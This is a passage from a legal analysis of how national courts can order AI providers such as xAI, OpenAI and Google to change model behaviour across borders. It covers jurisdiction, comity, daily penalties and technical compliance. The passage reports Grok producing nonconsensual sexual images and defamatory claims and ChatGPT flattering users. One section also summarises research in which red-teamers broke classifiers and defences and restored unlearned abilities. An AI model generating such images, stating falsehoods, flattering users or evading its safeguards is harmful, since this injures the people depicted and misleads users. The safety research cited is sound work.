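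People outside Australia could still watch the video despite the block. Axel Rudakubana watched it just before he murdered three girls in Southport, England, in July 2024, according to BBC News' *X refused to take down video viewed by Southport killer* (2025). Nobody can know whether he would have acted differently if he hadn't seen it. Under Justice Kennett's approach, whether X could show the video in Britain depended on British law.

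### British Columbia since 2025

British Columbia has taken a similar approach to Justice Abella's. In March 2025 the province's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small disputes, ordered internet platforms to remove an intimate image posted without consent. X blocked the image in Canada but left it visible elsewhere. In *Re X Corp* (2025), the tribunal found that X had disobeyed the order and imposed the maximum penalty of C$100,000.

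X had argued that the province's power ends at its border. Tribunal member Eric Regehr, who decided the case, had no authority to rule on constitutional arguments, so he presumed that the statute was valid. His decision is therefore weak authority on how far the province's power extends. His reasoning about the harm is more useful to other courts. He wrote that part of the harm is the victim's knowledge that people might see the image. Most of the world still could, so he thought geoblocking was "really not a solution at all".

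CFJC Today reports that X has asked the province's Supreme Court to review the order. The outcome could also affect AI tools, because the statute covers AI-generated deepfakes as well as real photographs (Government of British Columbia, 2026).

A second case from British Columbia involves an AI company, Clearview AI. The American firm collects photographs of faces from public websites and sells a face-search service, mainly to police forces. By 2023 it had about 30 billion images. The province's privacy commissioner ordered it to make "best efforts" to stop collecting images of people in the province without their consent, and to delete the ones it had. Clearview, which had already stopped serving Canadian customers, argued that the law no longer applied to it and that it could not exclude one province from its collection.

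In *Clearview AI Inc. v. British Columbia (Information and Privacy Commissioner)* (2026), the Court of Appeal for British Columbia upheld the commissioner's order. The court held that Clearview's inability to exclude the province strengthened the company's connection to it, because it meant access to British Columbia was essential to the business. The court also noted that Clearview had agreed, in an Illinois lawsuit, to take steps to avoid collecting data from that state's residents, and had never explained why it could not do something similar for British Columbia. In April 2026, Clearview applied for permission to appeal, according to the Supreme Court of Canada's docket for *Clearview AI Inc. v. Information and Privacy Commissioner for British Columbia* (2026).

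### One request, four connecting factors

Suppose a user in Brazil uploads a photograph of a woman who lives in Utrecht and asks an AI model to make her appear undressed. A Texas company runs the model on servers in Texas, and a Dutch court has jurisdiction over that company. Whether an order from that court covers this request depends on which connection with the Netherlands the judge considers decisive.

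| Connecting factor | Where it has mattered | Does a Dutch order cover the request? | Can the provider see the factor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of the user | EU search results, the Sydney video | No, the user is in Brazil | Usually, unless the user has a VPN |
| Place of upload | The Delhi ruling | No, the user uploaded the photograph in Brazil | Usually, unless the user has a VPN |
| Residence of the victim | The Amsterdam order, Clearview | Yes | Seldom, if all it has is a photograph |
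| Location of the company | Lawsuits in a provider's home courts | No, the company is in Texas | Always |

If the judge bases the order only on where users are, the company can comply by refusing requests from the Netherlands, and the user in Brazil still gets his picture. *Google v CNIL* would allow the judge to issue a broader order, but only after weighing the woman's privacy against the interests of users elsewhere.

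Under the Delhi rule, the Dutch court could order the picture blocked only for viewers in the Netherlands. A Brazilian court could order its removal worldwide, but the woman would have to find out that the user was in Brazil and then sue there. A Texas court could make the company change its model for everyone, but it would probably apply American law, which may protect her less.

An order based on the victim's residence covers the request directly. It is also the easiest of the wider orders to defend against foreign objections, because the court is protecting someone who lives in its country. The Amsterdam judge seems to have reasoned this way, since the order does not stop X Corp from spreading sexual images of invented children outside the Netherlands.

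A judge applying Justice Abella's test would ask what the order needs to be effective, without relying on any single factor. Since the woman lives in Utrecht but the user could be anywhere, a block limited to the Netherlands would fail, and the judge would probably order the company to stop such requests worldwide. If the judge also copied the safeguards of a freezing order, the worldwide order would bind the company in Texas but not a separate firm that owned the servers.

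### A border that the provider cannot see

A provider can obey an order about users in the Netherlands by geoblocking. Companies have done this since at least 2000, when a French judge told Yahoo to keep French users away from auctions of Nazi memorabilia. The block may be too coarse, as when X blocked an image in all of Canada because it could not block it in a single province, but its effect still stops at a border.

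A provider cannot sort photographs by where the person in them lives. As with the Amsterdam order, it can therefore be sure of obeying only if it refuses them all.

A rough calculation shows how strong this pressure is. About 18 million of the world's 8.2 billion people, or 0.22 percent, live in the Netherlands. Suppose users abroad made 1,000 undressing images a day of people chosen at random. On average about two would show a Dutch resident, and the provider would have to refuse all 1,000 requests to prevent them. If it refused none, the chance that a day's images included no Dutch resident would be 0.9978 to the power of 1,000, or about 11 percent, so it would breach the order on almost nine days out of ten. Under the Amsterdam judgment, each of those days could cost it €100,000, up to the maximum.

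The real figure is probably lower, because people mostly do this to someone they know or to a celebrity. But even if only one picture in 100,000 showed a Dutch resident, the provider would not know which one.

A judge can reduce an order's worldwide effect by requiring best efforts instead of perfect compliance. Under an order like the one against Clearview, the provider would have to act on whatever clues it had, such as location data in the photograph, the woman's name or a remark by the user that she lives in Utrecht, but it would not be at fault each time it missed someone. Such an order has less effect outside the Netherlands, but it also gives the woman less protection, and the parties may argue over whether the provider tried hard enough.

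The provider could also try to find out where people live. It could ask users for proof of the person's address, but they could easily forge it. It could instead compare each face with a register of Dutch residents, but this would require a face database much like the one that got Clearview into trouble, which would work against the aim of protecting privacy.

How much the worldwide effect matters depends on what people elsewhere lose. If xAI stops generating images that undress people without their consent, users in Brazil lose nothing they had much right to. But if a court banned AI caricatures of its country's residents under a strict insult law, the provider would again be unable to tell who lived there. Its safest response would be to refuse caricatures of real people everywhere, including in countries where they are an ordinary part of politics.

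Some victims are easier to locate. If someone uses an AI agent to break into a hospital's network, the network's internet address usually shows which country the hospital is in. A court could therefore order a provider to stop users anywhere in the world from attacking local hospitals. The provider could comply without protecting hospitals in other countries, but it would have trouble justifying that choice.

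## Comity objections and conflicting orders

A worldwide order will eventually stop a provider from offering something that another country's law allows. Judges discuss this problem as a matter of comity, which Justice Kennett cited when he refused to extend the order over the Sydney stabbing video. Comity is a reason for restraint, but a judge can decide that other reasons outweigh it.

### What comity asks of a judge

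The best-known definition of comity comes from the US Supreme Court in *Hilton v. Guyot* (1895). The liquidator of a French firm had won a judgment in France against two New York merchants and sought to enforce it in American courts. Justice Gray described comity as "the recognition which one nation allows within its territory" to another nation's laws and rulings. In a passage quoted in Transnational Litigation Blog's *Throwback Thursday*, he placed it between an absolute obligation and "mere courtesy and good will". The Court refused, by five votes to four, to treat the French judgment as final, because French courts would have re-examined an American one.

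Transnational Litigation Blog's *A Primer on International Comity* calls this definition incomplete. Comity can be a reason for a judge to give effect to a foreign decision, as in *Hilton*, but it can also be a reason to hold back and leave room for foreign interests. The primer prefers the *Restatement*'s wording, "deference to foreign states that is not required by international law".

A judge who takes comity seriously will ask what other countries allow, whether a narrower order would work, and whether an ambiguous statute applies abroad. Comity does not require the judge to refuse a worldwide order or to judge a company only by the law of its headquarters. Beyond that, its content is vague. In *Comity as Conflict*, Childress (2010) ranks it among the most important and least understood principles that American courts use in international cases.

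The most usable test comes from the appeal court that upheld the worldwide order against Google in the Equustek case. Justice Groberman wrote that a judge should not make an order if there is a realistic possibility that it will offend another state's "core values". He saw no such risk there, because nobody had suggested that any country valued the right to advertise goods that infringe intellectual property.

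### Four objections to worldwide orders

The most common objection to a worldwide order is that it exports one country's speech rules. If a Dutch judge forbids a model to produce something anywhere, people in Brazil lose it without having had a say in Dutch law. But if the judge refuses the order and users abroad may keep generating fake nude images of a woman in Utrecht, she has to live with the laws of whichever countries permit it. Since one country's rules will affect another's residents either way, the judge can at least ask who has more at stake.

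Critics also worry that other courts will imitate worldwide orders, because a court that claims power over a company's conduct everywhere cannot easily deny the same power to a court in Moscow or Riyadh. If each of 190 countries independently had a 1 percent chance of banning a particular piece of political criticism worldwide, the chance that at least one would ban it would be about 85 percent. Defenders of worldwide orders reply that censors do not wait for a Dutch or Canadian precedent, and that a company's obedience depends mostly on what it could lose in the country issuing the order. That is true, but a company that has obeyed one worldwide order will find it harder to justify refusing the next. The danger is smaller if the first order concerns something that nearly every country prohibits, because it is then a precedent only for similar cases.

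One court may also forbid a company from doing what another requires. Judges usually answer that such conflicts are rare and that they can change the order if one arises, as Justice Abella offered to do for Google. That protects the company less if it owes a penalty for every day it waits for the change.

Finally, a court order can bypass diplomacy. Governments can trade concessions and agree on common rules, whereas a judge hears one claimant and one company. But a treaty on AI output could take a decade, and a victim cannot make her government negotiate one. Foreign governments can also submit their views to the court, so a lawsuit need not exclude them.

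### A difference between laws and a true conflict

A true conflict arises only when obeying one country's order means breaking another's law. If one country forbids an image and another permits but does not require it, a provider can obey both by not making the image.

The US Supreme Court relied on this distinction in *Hartford Fire Insurance v. California* (1993). American states had accused London reinsurers of conspiring to limit what US insurance policies would cover. The British government supported the reinsurers and argued that their conduct was lawful in Britain. Five of the nine judges found no conflict, because British law did not require the reinsurers to do anything that American law prohibited. Justice Scalia, in dissent, thought a judge should weigh the British interest even if a company could obey both laws.

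Under the majority's test, the Amsterdam order creates no true conflict, since no American law requires xAI to generate images that undress people. Orders about records are more likely to cause one. In May 2025 a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, because they might be evidence in copyright cases. Users in Europe have a right under the GDPR to have personal data erased. The GDPR makes an exception for data needed in legal claims, so OpenAI might have been able to obey both the order and the GDPR, but its position was much closer to a true conflict than xAI's. The duty to keep new conversations ended that autumn.

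The test favours whichever country prohibits more. Free speech laws usually permit speech without requiring it, so a company rarely breaks the law by staying silent. A legislature can change this by forbidding companies to obey certain foreign rules. The EU did so in 1996, when it banned European companies from complying with some American sanctions on Cuba and Iran.

### Google's countersuit in California

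Google lost in the Supreme Court of Canada on 28 June 2017. Less than four weeks later it sued Equustek in a federal court in California and asked for a declaration that nobody could enforce the Canadian order in the United States. Equustek did not defend the case. Judge Edward Davila granted a preliminary injunction on 2 November and gave a final ruling for Google on 14 December.

*Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunctive Relief* (2017), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, rests on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from liability for what others post. Google had to show that it was an online service, that someone else had provided the information, and that the Canadian order treated Google as its publisher. The judge found that Google met all three conditions and wrote that the Canadian order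 "threatens free speech on the global internet". He did not decide whether that order also violated comity or the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

Google then asked the Canadian trial court to cancel or change the order. It argued that another country had now found the order offensive to its core values, an event Justice Groberman had imagined but thought unlikely. In *Equustek Solutions Inc. v. Jack* (2018), Justice Smith of the Supreme Court of British Columbia refused. He held that the American ruling did not show that Google would break American law by obeying the Canadian order. Obeying would have broken American law if, for example, Datalink had persuaded an American court to make Google link to its websites. The Canadian order only restricted a choice that American law left to Google.

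Justice Smith added that Google had not proved a violation of core values either, because Judge Davila had declined to rule on the First Amendment and had heard only one side. He also noted that Google had earlier accepted that most countries would regard selling pirated goods as wrong. In his view, the California ruling prevented enforcement in American courts but did not limit a Canadian court's power over a company within its jurisdiction.

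His reading, under which only a true conflict counts, leaves little of the protection that Justice Abella had promised for free expression. She had counted "interfering with freedom of expression" among the violations of foreign law that could justify changing the order. But the First Amendment restrains governments, so a private company cannot violate it by removing a link. A provider with a contested American ruling based squarely on the First Amendment would have a better argument than Google had, at least under the core values test.

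Langlois' *Unenforceability in the U.S. a Non-Starter*, a Canadian law firm's comment, predicts that foreign companies that cannot lawfully obey a Canadian order will go to their home courts, as Google did. Google gained little in practice. It had removed Datalink's sites from its results worldwide only when the Canadian court ordered it to in June 2014, and it still had to keep them out despite two U.S. rulings in its favour.

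An AI provider would also find it harder to rely on Section 230. Google won because Datalink had written the websites, while an AI model generates the disputed output itself. xAI could repeat its Amsterdam argument that the user makes the image and Grok is only an instrument, but the statute treats anyone who helps create content, even in part, as a provider of it. That seems to include a company whose model draws the picture.

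### Suing the judge

Google sued the company that had won the order against it. Rumble, a video platform, and Trump Media, whose social network Truth Social relies on Rumble's servers, instead sued a judge, Alexandre de Moraes of Brazil's Supreme Court, in Florida. The companies complain that he ordered the suspension of American accounts belonging to an outspoken political commentator, which would have hidden the posts from Americans too. De Moraes had also had X blocked throughout Brazil in 2024.

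The dates below come mainly from the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Trump Media & Technology Group Corp. v. De Moraes*, which follows the court file, and from the Federal Register's official record of the sanctions.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 February 2025 | Rumble and Trump Media sue |
| 25 February 2025 | Judge Mary Scriven refuses an emergency order |
| 11 July 2025 | Moraes orders Rumble to block an account in Brazil and hand over user data |
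| 30 July 2025 | The United States imposes sanctions on Moraes |
| 12 December 2025 | The United States lifts them |
| 22 May 2026 | Judge Scriven lets the companies serve Moraes by email |
| 15 June 2026 | Brazil asks to join the case and have it dismissed |
| 23 June 2026 | Judge Scriven lets Brazil join and postpones her decision on dismissal |

Judge Scriven refused the emergency order because nobody had yet properly served the Brazilian orders on the companies or tried to enforce them in the United States. For the same reason, the companies did not have to obey the orders there. The ruling helped Rumble, but it did not protect the company from anything Brazil might do within its own borders.

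The July 2025 order was narrower in territory, requiring Rumble to block the account only within Brazil, and carried a daily penalty of R$100,000, about $20,000. Rumble objects that handing over the user's data would break the Stored Communications Act, an American privacy law. That could be a true conflict, depending on the data. The Act generally prohibits a provider from disclosing the contents of private communications, but is much less strict about giving a foreign government a user's account details.

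In its June order in *Trump Media & Technology Group Corp. v. De Moraes* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida recorded Brazil's claim to be the real defendant. If the judge agrees, the companies will have to overcome the immunity that American law gives foreign states. *Trump Media and Rumble Refuse to Drop Their US Lawsuit* (Lopez, 2026) reports that they refused to drop the case. On 12 August, Brazil's attorney general's office said it had again pressed for dismissal. *AGU defende arquivamento de processo contra Moraes nos EUA* (Richter, 2026) reports its argument that a panel of five Supreme Court judges had approved Moraes' decisions, which makes them look less like the acts of one man. No ruling on dismissal has been reported since.

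Comity helps both sides. Rumble and Trump Media use it to argue that a Brazilian judge should not decide what Americans can see, and Brazil's immunity rests on the same principle. Google avoided the immunity problem by suing a private firm, and got an interim injunction in 101 days. The two companies suing over the Brazilian orders have waited more than 21 months and still have no decision on whether those orders are enforceable.

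The sanctions put pressure on Moraes more quickly. The official grounds were arbitrary pretrial detention and violating freedom of expression, so orders to platforms were at most part of the reason. Reuters' *US considers new sanctions on Brazilian judge, FT reports* (2026) links the sanctions to former president Jair Bolsonaro's trial for attempting a coup. The sanctions lasted 135 days. Bloomberg's *US Lifts Sanctions on Brazil Judge Who Led Bolsonaro Trial* (2025) presents their removal as part of repairing relations between the two countries, and notes that Moraes had refused to back down.

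The dispute has since revived. In August 2026, Reuters relayed a report that the US government had discussed new sanctions on him. In an October letter to a Democratic member of Congress, the State Department accused him of grave human rights violations, according to Estadão Conteúdo's *Governo Trump diz apoiar eleição livre no Brasil* (2026). It is unclear whether new sanctions followed.

### American resistance to foreign regulators

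4chan, an American message board, has taken similar action against a regulator. Ofcom, which enforces Britain's Online Safety Act, had demanded information about how 4chan assessed the risk of illegal content. In August 2025 4chan and another forum, Kiwi Farms, sued Ofcom in Washington, DC, arguing that its demands violated the First Amendment and that it could not impose them on American companies by email. In October Ofcom fined 4chan £20,000 for not answering, plus £100 a day for up to 60 days. As a foreign public body, Ofcom can claim immunity much as Brazil has. 4chan has no British office or staff, so ignoring Ofcom is less risky for it than for a large AI provider with British customers.

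The US government has also tried to discourage companies from obeying foreign rules. In August 2025 the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, warned large technology companies by letter that censoring Americans to satisfy foreign laws might violate American consumer law. The letter does not establish that such censorship is illegal, but if a court agreed with it, a provider that obeyed a worldwide order could show the kind of conflict Justice Smith described, in which obeying the order is illegal.

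In December 2025 the State Department also announced visa bans on a former EU commissioner and four campaigners, including Imran Ahmed of the Center for Countering Digital Hate. A month later his organisation published its estimate of how many sexualised images Grok had produced. A group considering a lawsuit against an American AI company now has to consider whether its staff may be barred from entering the United States.

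In late 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, the first penalty under the Digital Services Act, after finding, among other things, that X's blue checkmarks misled users. X asked the EU's General Court to annul the fine, and on 24 September 2026 the US Justice Department said it had applied to support X there. Cook and Chan (2026), in *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, quote a senior Justice Department official, Brett Shumate, who accused the Commission of trying to regulate American companies "not present or operating within its jurisdiction". That description does not fit X, which serves European users through its company in Dublin. A Commission spokesman replied that making laws to protect its citizens was the EU's "sovereign right".

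Whatever the merits of its case, the Justice Department respected comity by presenting it to the deciding court, which can reject it. Sanctions on a judge, by contrast, make it personally riskier to rule against an American company, and a judge in a smaller country may consider that risk before the company has argued anything.

### Anti-suit injunctions

A court can also try to stop the foreign case itself with an anti-suit injunction, which orders a party not to start or continue proceedings in another country, or not to enforce an order it has won there. The injunction binds the party and not the foreign court, but the effect on the foreign court may be much the same. The Transnational Litigation Blog lists reluctance to use these injunctions among the ways American courts show comity.

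Microsoft obtained an anti-suit injunction against Motorola in 2012. Motorola had sued it in Germany over video patents and was about to win an order that would stop sales of Windows and the Xbox there. A judge in Seattle, who was already hearing a dispute about Motorola's promise to license those patents on reasonable terms, forbade Motorola to enforce the German order. The Ninth Circuit upheld the injunction. It asked whether the American case would settle the German one, whether the German case threatened the American court's ability to decide, and whether the effect on comity was tolerable.

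xAI would find it much harder to get such an injunction against Offlimits. Motorola was an American company with a contract at issue in Seattle, while Offlimits is a Dutch foundation enforcing Dutch and EU law for people who live in the Netherlands. No American case would settle that claim. A court in California would also need jurisdiction over Offlimits, though this may be less of an obstacle than it seems. After the French order over Nazi memorabilia, Yahoo went to court in California against the campaign groups that had won it. In 2006 most of the Ninth Circuit's judges found jurisdiction over them, partly because they had served court papers on Yahoo there and won an order that required it to act there. The case failed anyway, because some judges thought it premature and others disagreed about jurisdiction. But even a weak suit in California could cost a small foundation more than its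 whole case in Amsterdam.

The foreign court can retaliate. In 2019 a Munich court ordered the car parts maker Continental to withdraw its American subsidiary's request in California for an anti-suit injunction against Nokia. Since 2004 the EU's Court of Justice has forbidden member states' courts to issue anti-suit injunctions against proceedings in one another's courts, because they are supposed to trust each other.

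### How far the speech objection applies to AI

A model's output may not count as speech under the First Amendment. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a suit over a teenager's suicide after long conversations with a chatbot, declined to hold at that early stage that the chatbot's words were protected. Developers can still argue that they express views through how they train a model, and users can argue that they have a right to receive information. How much the First Amendment question matters to a foreign judge depends on what the order forbids.

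The comity objection is weakest for material that is illegal almost everywhere, such as sexual images of real children. Few governments would object if a foreign judge ordered a provider to stop producing them. But in 2002 the US Supreme Court struck down a ban on virtual child pornography made without real children, although American law still prohibits such images if they are obscene. The Amsterdam judge refused to extend the order against X Corp to images of invented children abroad, which avoided a possible conflict with American law. A 2025 US law makes it a crime to publish undressed images of real adults without their consent, but it does not generally prohibit making them, and xAI is still challenging Minnesota's broader ban on constitutional grounds. A Dutch order that protects Dutch residents can probably survive the objection, since users abroad lose so little.

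Political output is very different. In July 2025 a court in Ankara ordered a block within Turkey on Grok posts that insulted President Erdoğan. If the court had ordered xAI to stop Grok from insulting him anywhere, it would have given Turkey's president protection from American users that the American president does not have. A judge who followed Justice Groberman's test would have to refuse such an order.

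Defamation is nearly as difficult. Suppose a model falsely tells users that a Dutch politician took bribes. Dutch law might require the provider to stop, while American law would require much stronger proof of fault to hold anyone liable for statements about a politician. A filter that blocks the false claim may also block accurate reports of a later investigation. The judge could limit the order to one false statement, or to users in the Netherlands, where most of the damage to the politician's reputation would probably occur. A worldwide ban on linking the politician with corruption would go too far.

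For AI agents, the answer depends on the task. Breaking into a hospital's network is a crime in most countries, and it is not protected speech when an agent does it by writing code. But countries disagree about other things an agent might do, such as copying public web pages, sending leaked documents to a journalist or ordering abortion pills for a user. A single task may mix reading, writing and acting, so a ban on one step could also stop lawful research. The hospitals could reduce this problem by asking the judge to forbid only unauthorised access to their own computers.

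## What a provider must change to obey

Suppose a judge grants the hospitals' narrow request and forbids the provider to let anyone use its model to break into the hospitals' computers. The provider's engineers must then implement that order in a system that handles millions of requests a day. They can intervene in eight places, listed here roughly from quickest to slowest.

| Change | Time needed | Can it stop at a border? | Effect on lawful uses |
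|---|---|---|---|
| Account limits | Minutes to hours | Yes | Small for single suspensions, large if whole groups lose access |
| System instructions | Hours | Yes | Hard to predict |
| Removal of a feature | Hours to days | Yes | Everyone affected loses the feature |
| Input filters | Hours for a new rule, weeks for a new classifier | Yes | Some harmless requests fail |
| Output filters | About the same | Yes | Some harmless results disappear |
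| Further training | Weeks | Only with a separate model for that country | The model may become overcautious on related subjects |
| Removal of learned material | Weeks for a partial removal, months for a new model | Only with a separate model | The model may lose related knowledge |
| Withdrawal of the model | About a day to switch off, months to replace | Yes | Every user affected loses the model |

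These times are rough and assume that the provider already has working filters. System instructions are text that the provider puts before every conversation. An input filter checks a request, including any uploaded photograph, before the model receives it, and an output filter checks the result before the user sees it. Further training changes the model's weights. One set of weights usually serves every country, so a provider that retrains the model only for Dutch users has to run a second model.

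A willing company can change a deployed chatbot quickly, as OpenAI did after a faulty update in April 2025 made ChatGPT flatter its users. By its own account, OpenAI changed the system instructions late on a Sunday night, which removed much of the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. xAI took 11 days to restrict Grok's image generation to paying users. Engineers can make that change in an afternoon, so most of the delay probably came from deciding to make it.

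The quick changes are also crude. If the provider in the hospitals' case stops its agents from probing other people's networks, security testers hired by hospitals can no longer use them to find weaknesses. A filter that recognises the hospitals' internet addresses blocks less legitimate work, but it needs an exception for those testers. An output filter for sexual images can recognise a naked body but can't tell from the picture whether the person consented, so it must either block lawful images as well or rely on what the user claims.

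### How well safeguards hold

Safeguards have improved, but skilled and patient people still get past them. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) tested input and output filters against questions about chemical and biological weapons. Of 10,000 synthetic attack prompts, 86 percent succeeded against the unprotected model and 4.4 percent against the filtered one. The filters raised refusals of ordinary requests by only 0.38 percentage points but required almost 24 percent more computation. Anthropic then invited the public to try to bypass the filters in an eight-level challenge, and four of the 339 participants passed every level.

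Companies' own tests can be far too optimistic. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues examined 12 published defences, most of which reportedly stopped almost all attacks. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defences. These were research defences for text models, and few Grok users have comparable skill. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that it had broken the safeguards of every system it tested. But for one kind of biological request, this took about ten minutes on one model and more than seven hours on another released six months later.

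A good safeguard therefore stops most casual users and slows the rest. That could prevent most of the harm from undressing images, which became common because anyone on X could make one in seconds. Grok's safeguards did not meet that standard at first. Reuters found in early February that Grok still sexualised pictures of people after users warned it that the subjects did not consent, according to Claims Journal's *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit* (2026).

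### Lyrics inside a model

Filters leave the forbidden material in the model. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Cooper et al., 2024) distinguishes between removing information from a model and suppressing it in the outputs, and warns lawmakers not to confuse the two. "Unlearning" methods try to remove material without training a new model. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper et al., 2025) tested leading methods and found that a very small amount of further training could restore the removed abilities. This matters less for a hosted model, because ordinary users cannot retrain its weights, but a court may object to the material being in the model at all.

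GEMA, a German society that manages songwriters' rights, obtained such a ruling against OpenAI in November 2025, in LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025). It was a judgment after a full first-instance case, not an interim injunction. GEMA's lawyers had asked ChatGPT for the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, using questions as simple as "What are the lyrics?" With web search switched off, ChatGPT reproduced recognisable parts of them. The court concluded that two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, contained the lyrics.

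The Munich Regional Court imposed two bans, each with a fine of up to €250,000 per violation. One forbids OpenAI to reproduce the lyrics in its answers, which a good output filter could largely prevent. The other forbids it to reproduce them inside its language models. A filter cannot prevent that, so OpenAI would have to remove the lyrics from its models, train a new model or buy a licence. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*, notes that the judges accepted copying to assemble training data but objected to what the model had kept.

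OpenAI told the judges that an order of unclear scope might force it to withdraw ChatGPT from Germany, and asked for at least six months to adapt. The judges refused because OpenAI had known of the complaint since GEMA's warning letter a year earlier and, by its own account, needed six months to train a new model. OpenAI also asked for security based on about 18 months of lost profits. The judges set the security at €200,000 for each ban, partly because OpenAI had not substantiated its figures.

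Six months may be reasonable for song lyrics, but it is twice as long as the period from the launch of Grok's editing feature to the Amsterdam judgment. In an emergency, a judge who wants material removed from the weights will also need a filter or a withdrawal until a new model is ready.

It is unclear whether the ban on copies inside the models applies outside Germany. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* describes it as covering storage on infrastructure in Germany. The operative part of the judgment contains no such limit, although one would make sense because copyright is territorial. If that reading is right, OpenAI could obey this ban by moving the models to servers in another country, without changing their weights. It would still need to keep the lyrics out of answers to German users. Hogan Lovells lists the case as pending on appeal. In the same month as the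 Munich ruling, the High Court in London held in the *Getty* case that an image model does not store the photographs used to train it. An order to remove learned material may therefore be available in one country and not in another.

### One failure in a million

A ban that a single violation would breach is poorly suited to generative AI systems because their outputs depend partly on chance. Grok posted about 4.6 million images in 11 days, or about 418,000 a day. If each image independently has a probability *p* of being prohibited, the chance of at least one violation in a day is 1 − (1 − *p*)^418,000.

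| Failure rate per image | Expected violations a day | Chance of at least one that day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 4.2 | 98% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.42 | 34% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.04 | 4% |

At one failure per million images, a provider would break such a ban on about 125 days a year. The Amsterdam penalty of €100,000 a day would reach its €10 million maximum in less than ten months. The provider would need a failure rate of about one in three billion to have a 95 percent chance of going a full year without a violation.

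The assumptions behind these figures are debatable. The volume comes from the first days of a popular new feature. Failures also tend to cluster because a user who finds a way past the filter will use it repeatedly, so the same number of violations would fall on fewer days.

More importantly, the table assumes that the order protects everyone. The Amsterdam ban on undressing images protects only people who live in the Netherlands, about 0.22 percent of the world's population. If xAI installed an imperfect filter worldwide and Grok still made four prohibited images a day of people chosen at random, it would breach the ban only about three times a year. The filter must work everywhere, but it can be far less reliable than one that had to protect everyone.

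### Duties of result and duties of effort

Civil lawyers distinguish between a duty to achieve a result and a duty to make a reasonable effort. A carrier must deliver the parcel, while a doctor must treat the patient carefully but does not promise a cure. The Amsterdam ban imposes a duty of result, whereas the order requiring Clearview to make "best efforts" to stop collecting images of British Columbians' faces imposes a duty of effort.

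German courts have so far imposed duties of result on AI companies. On 6 August 2025, Grok's account on X gave a German user a list of organisations that supposedly depended on state funding. The list included the campaign group Campact, and the post claimed that a large share of Campact's money came from the federal government. Campact denied receiving any state money and asked for an interim injunction. Hamburg's regional court granted it without a hearing on 23 September, while the post was still online (LG Hamburg, 2025).

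xAI had been free to respond but submitted nothing on the facts. The judges held that it made no difference that an AI had written the post. xAI ran the account and had adopted the statement as its own by presenting it there. Users might even trust it more, because Grok described its statements as based on facts. Each violation can cost xAI up to €250,000.

heise online's *LG Hamburg* reports that xAI must now ensure that Grok never again falsely claims that taxpayers finance Campact. The order is narrower, since it prohibits the statement as it appeared in the post of 6 August. But German courts usually apply such a ban to later statements with the same substance, so deleting the post may not be enough. xAI could add a correction to the system instructions within hours, though the model might not always follow it. A filter that blocked any sentence about Campact and public money would be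 more reliable, but it would also block accurate reports of the court case.

LG München I (2026) dealt with the same problem in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results. In January 2026 an overview linked a publishing house to scams that apparently involved other companies. The publisher complained on 2 February, and eight days later a search produced similar text. By the hearing, the overviews had changed and warned readers not to confuse the publisher with a dubious firm. The judges still granted an interim injunction on 28 May. Google had not given a promise backed by a penalty, and it said it could not rule out that its algorithms would produce the false statements again.

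The judges were willing to consider that Google's duty to check a statement might begin only when someone complains. Google would have failed even that duty of effort, because it received the complaint and did not compare the overview with its sources. The ban itself makes no exception for effort, but a German court can impose the fine only if the company was at fault. A company that has good filters and reacts quickly to complaints has a defence against the fine, even though it has broken the ban.

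A duty of result is simple for the claimant, who only has to produce one prohibited output. But even a careful provider may break it, and may prefer to withdraw the function altogether. Under a duty of effort, a provider that has done its best is safe, but the claimant has to show what a reasonable provider would have done, usually without access to the defendant's tests. The provider can also point to its measures while the harm continues.

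A judge could combine the two. For Grok, an order might set a maximum failure rate of one per 100,000 prohibited requests, require xAI to close any reported gap within 48 hours, and make it switch off the function if it misses either target. xAI could obey such an order without a perfect filter, and Offlimits could check compliance without arguing about what is reasonable. But the judge would be tolerating some illegal images in advance. Few judges would do that for sexual images of real children, and switching off the function is probably the only acceptable answer there if the filters fail.

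### Permanent safeguards for one person

Jess Asato's claim against xAI in London shows how hard it is to word an order about a model's future behaviour. In January 2026, users made Grok produce sexualised images of her, including a video in which men chloroform her. She sued on 3 June, asking for an order that xAI comply with UK law (Stanciuc, 2026, *A UK MP's lawsuit could decide whether xAI answers*). An order in those terms would not specify what an engineer must do.

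Her July request is more specific. According to JURIST's *UK lawmaker suing Musk's xAI to stop Grok generating sexualized images* (2026), she wants xAI to erase all copies of the images and to take "effective and permanent technical measures" that would stop Grok from depicting her and xAI from using her data in training. She relies on section 167 of the Data Protection Act 2018, which lets a judge specify the steps a company must take and set a deadline. Her wording still describes a result, and the judge may want to know which steps would produce it.

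Protecting Asato is technically much easier than protecting every Dutch resident. If she gives xAI photographs of herself and consents to their use, xAI can compare them with uploaded pictures and with the images Grok generates. "Permanent" protection would require xAI to repeat this work for each new model. But because she is a politician, blocking all images of her would prevent lawful satire. A ban on training with her data would be harder to carry out, because her name appears in many news stories and parliamentary records. It might also leave Grok unable to explain how she voted.

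Asato's lawyers allege that Grok's system instructions told it there were "no restrictions on adult sexual content or offensive content" and that it should "assume good intent". If they are right, xAI could have made a useful first change in hours by deleting those two phrases. No court has ruled on the allegation. The company, now called SpaceXSI, argues in its defence of 29 October that obviously fictitious images cannot violate her privacy, that it did not write the users' prompts, and that she is not entitled to the order she seeks. Tech Times UK's *MP Who Campaigned Against AI Porn Says Grok Generated Sexualised Images* (2026) reports that the court had not granted the order by late October. Asato waited 148 days for a defence, whereas Offlimits had its judgment 35 days after applying to the court.

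### Checking that the provider has obeyed

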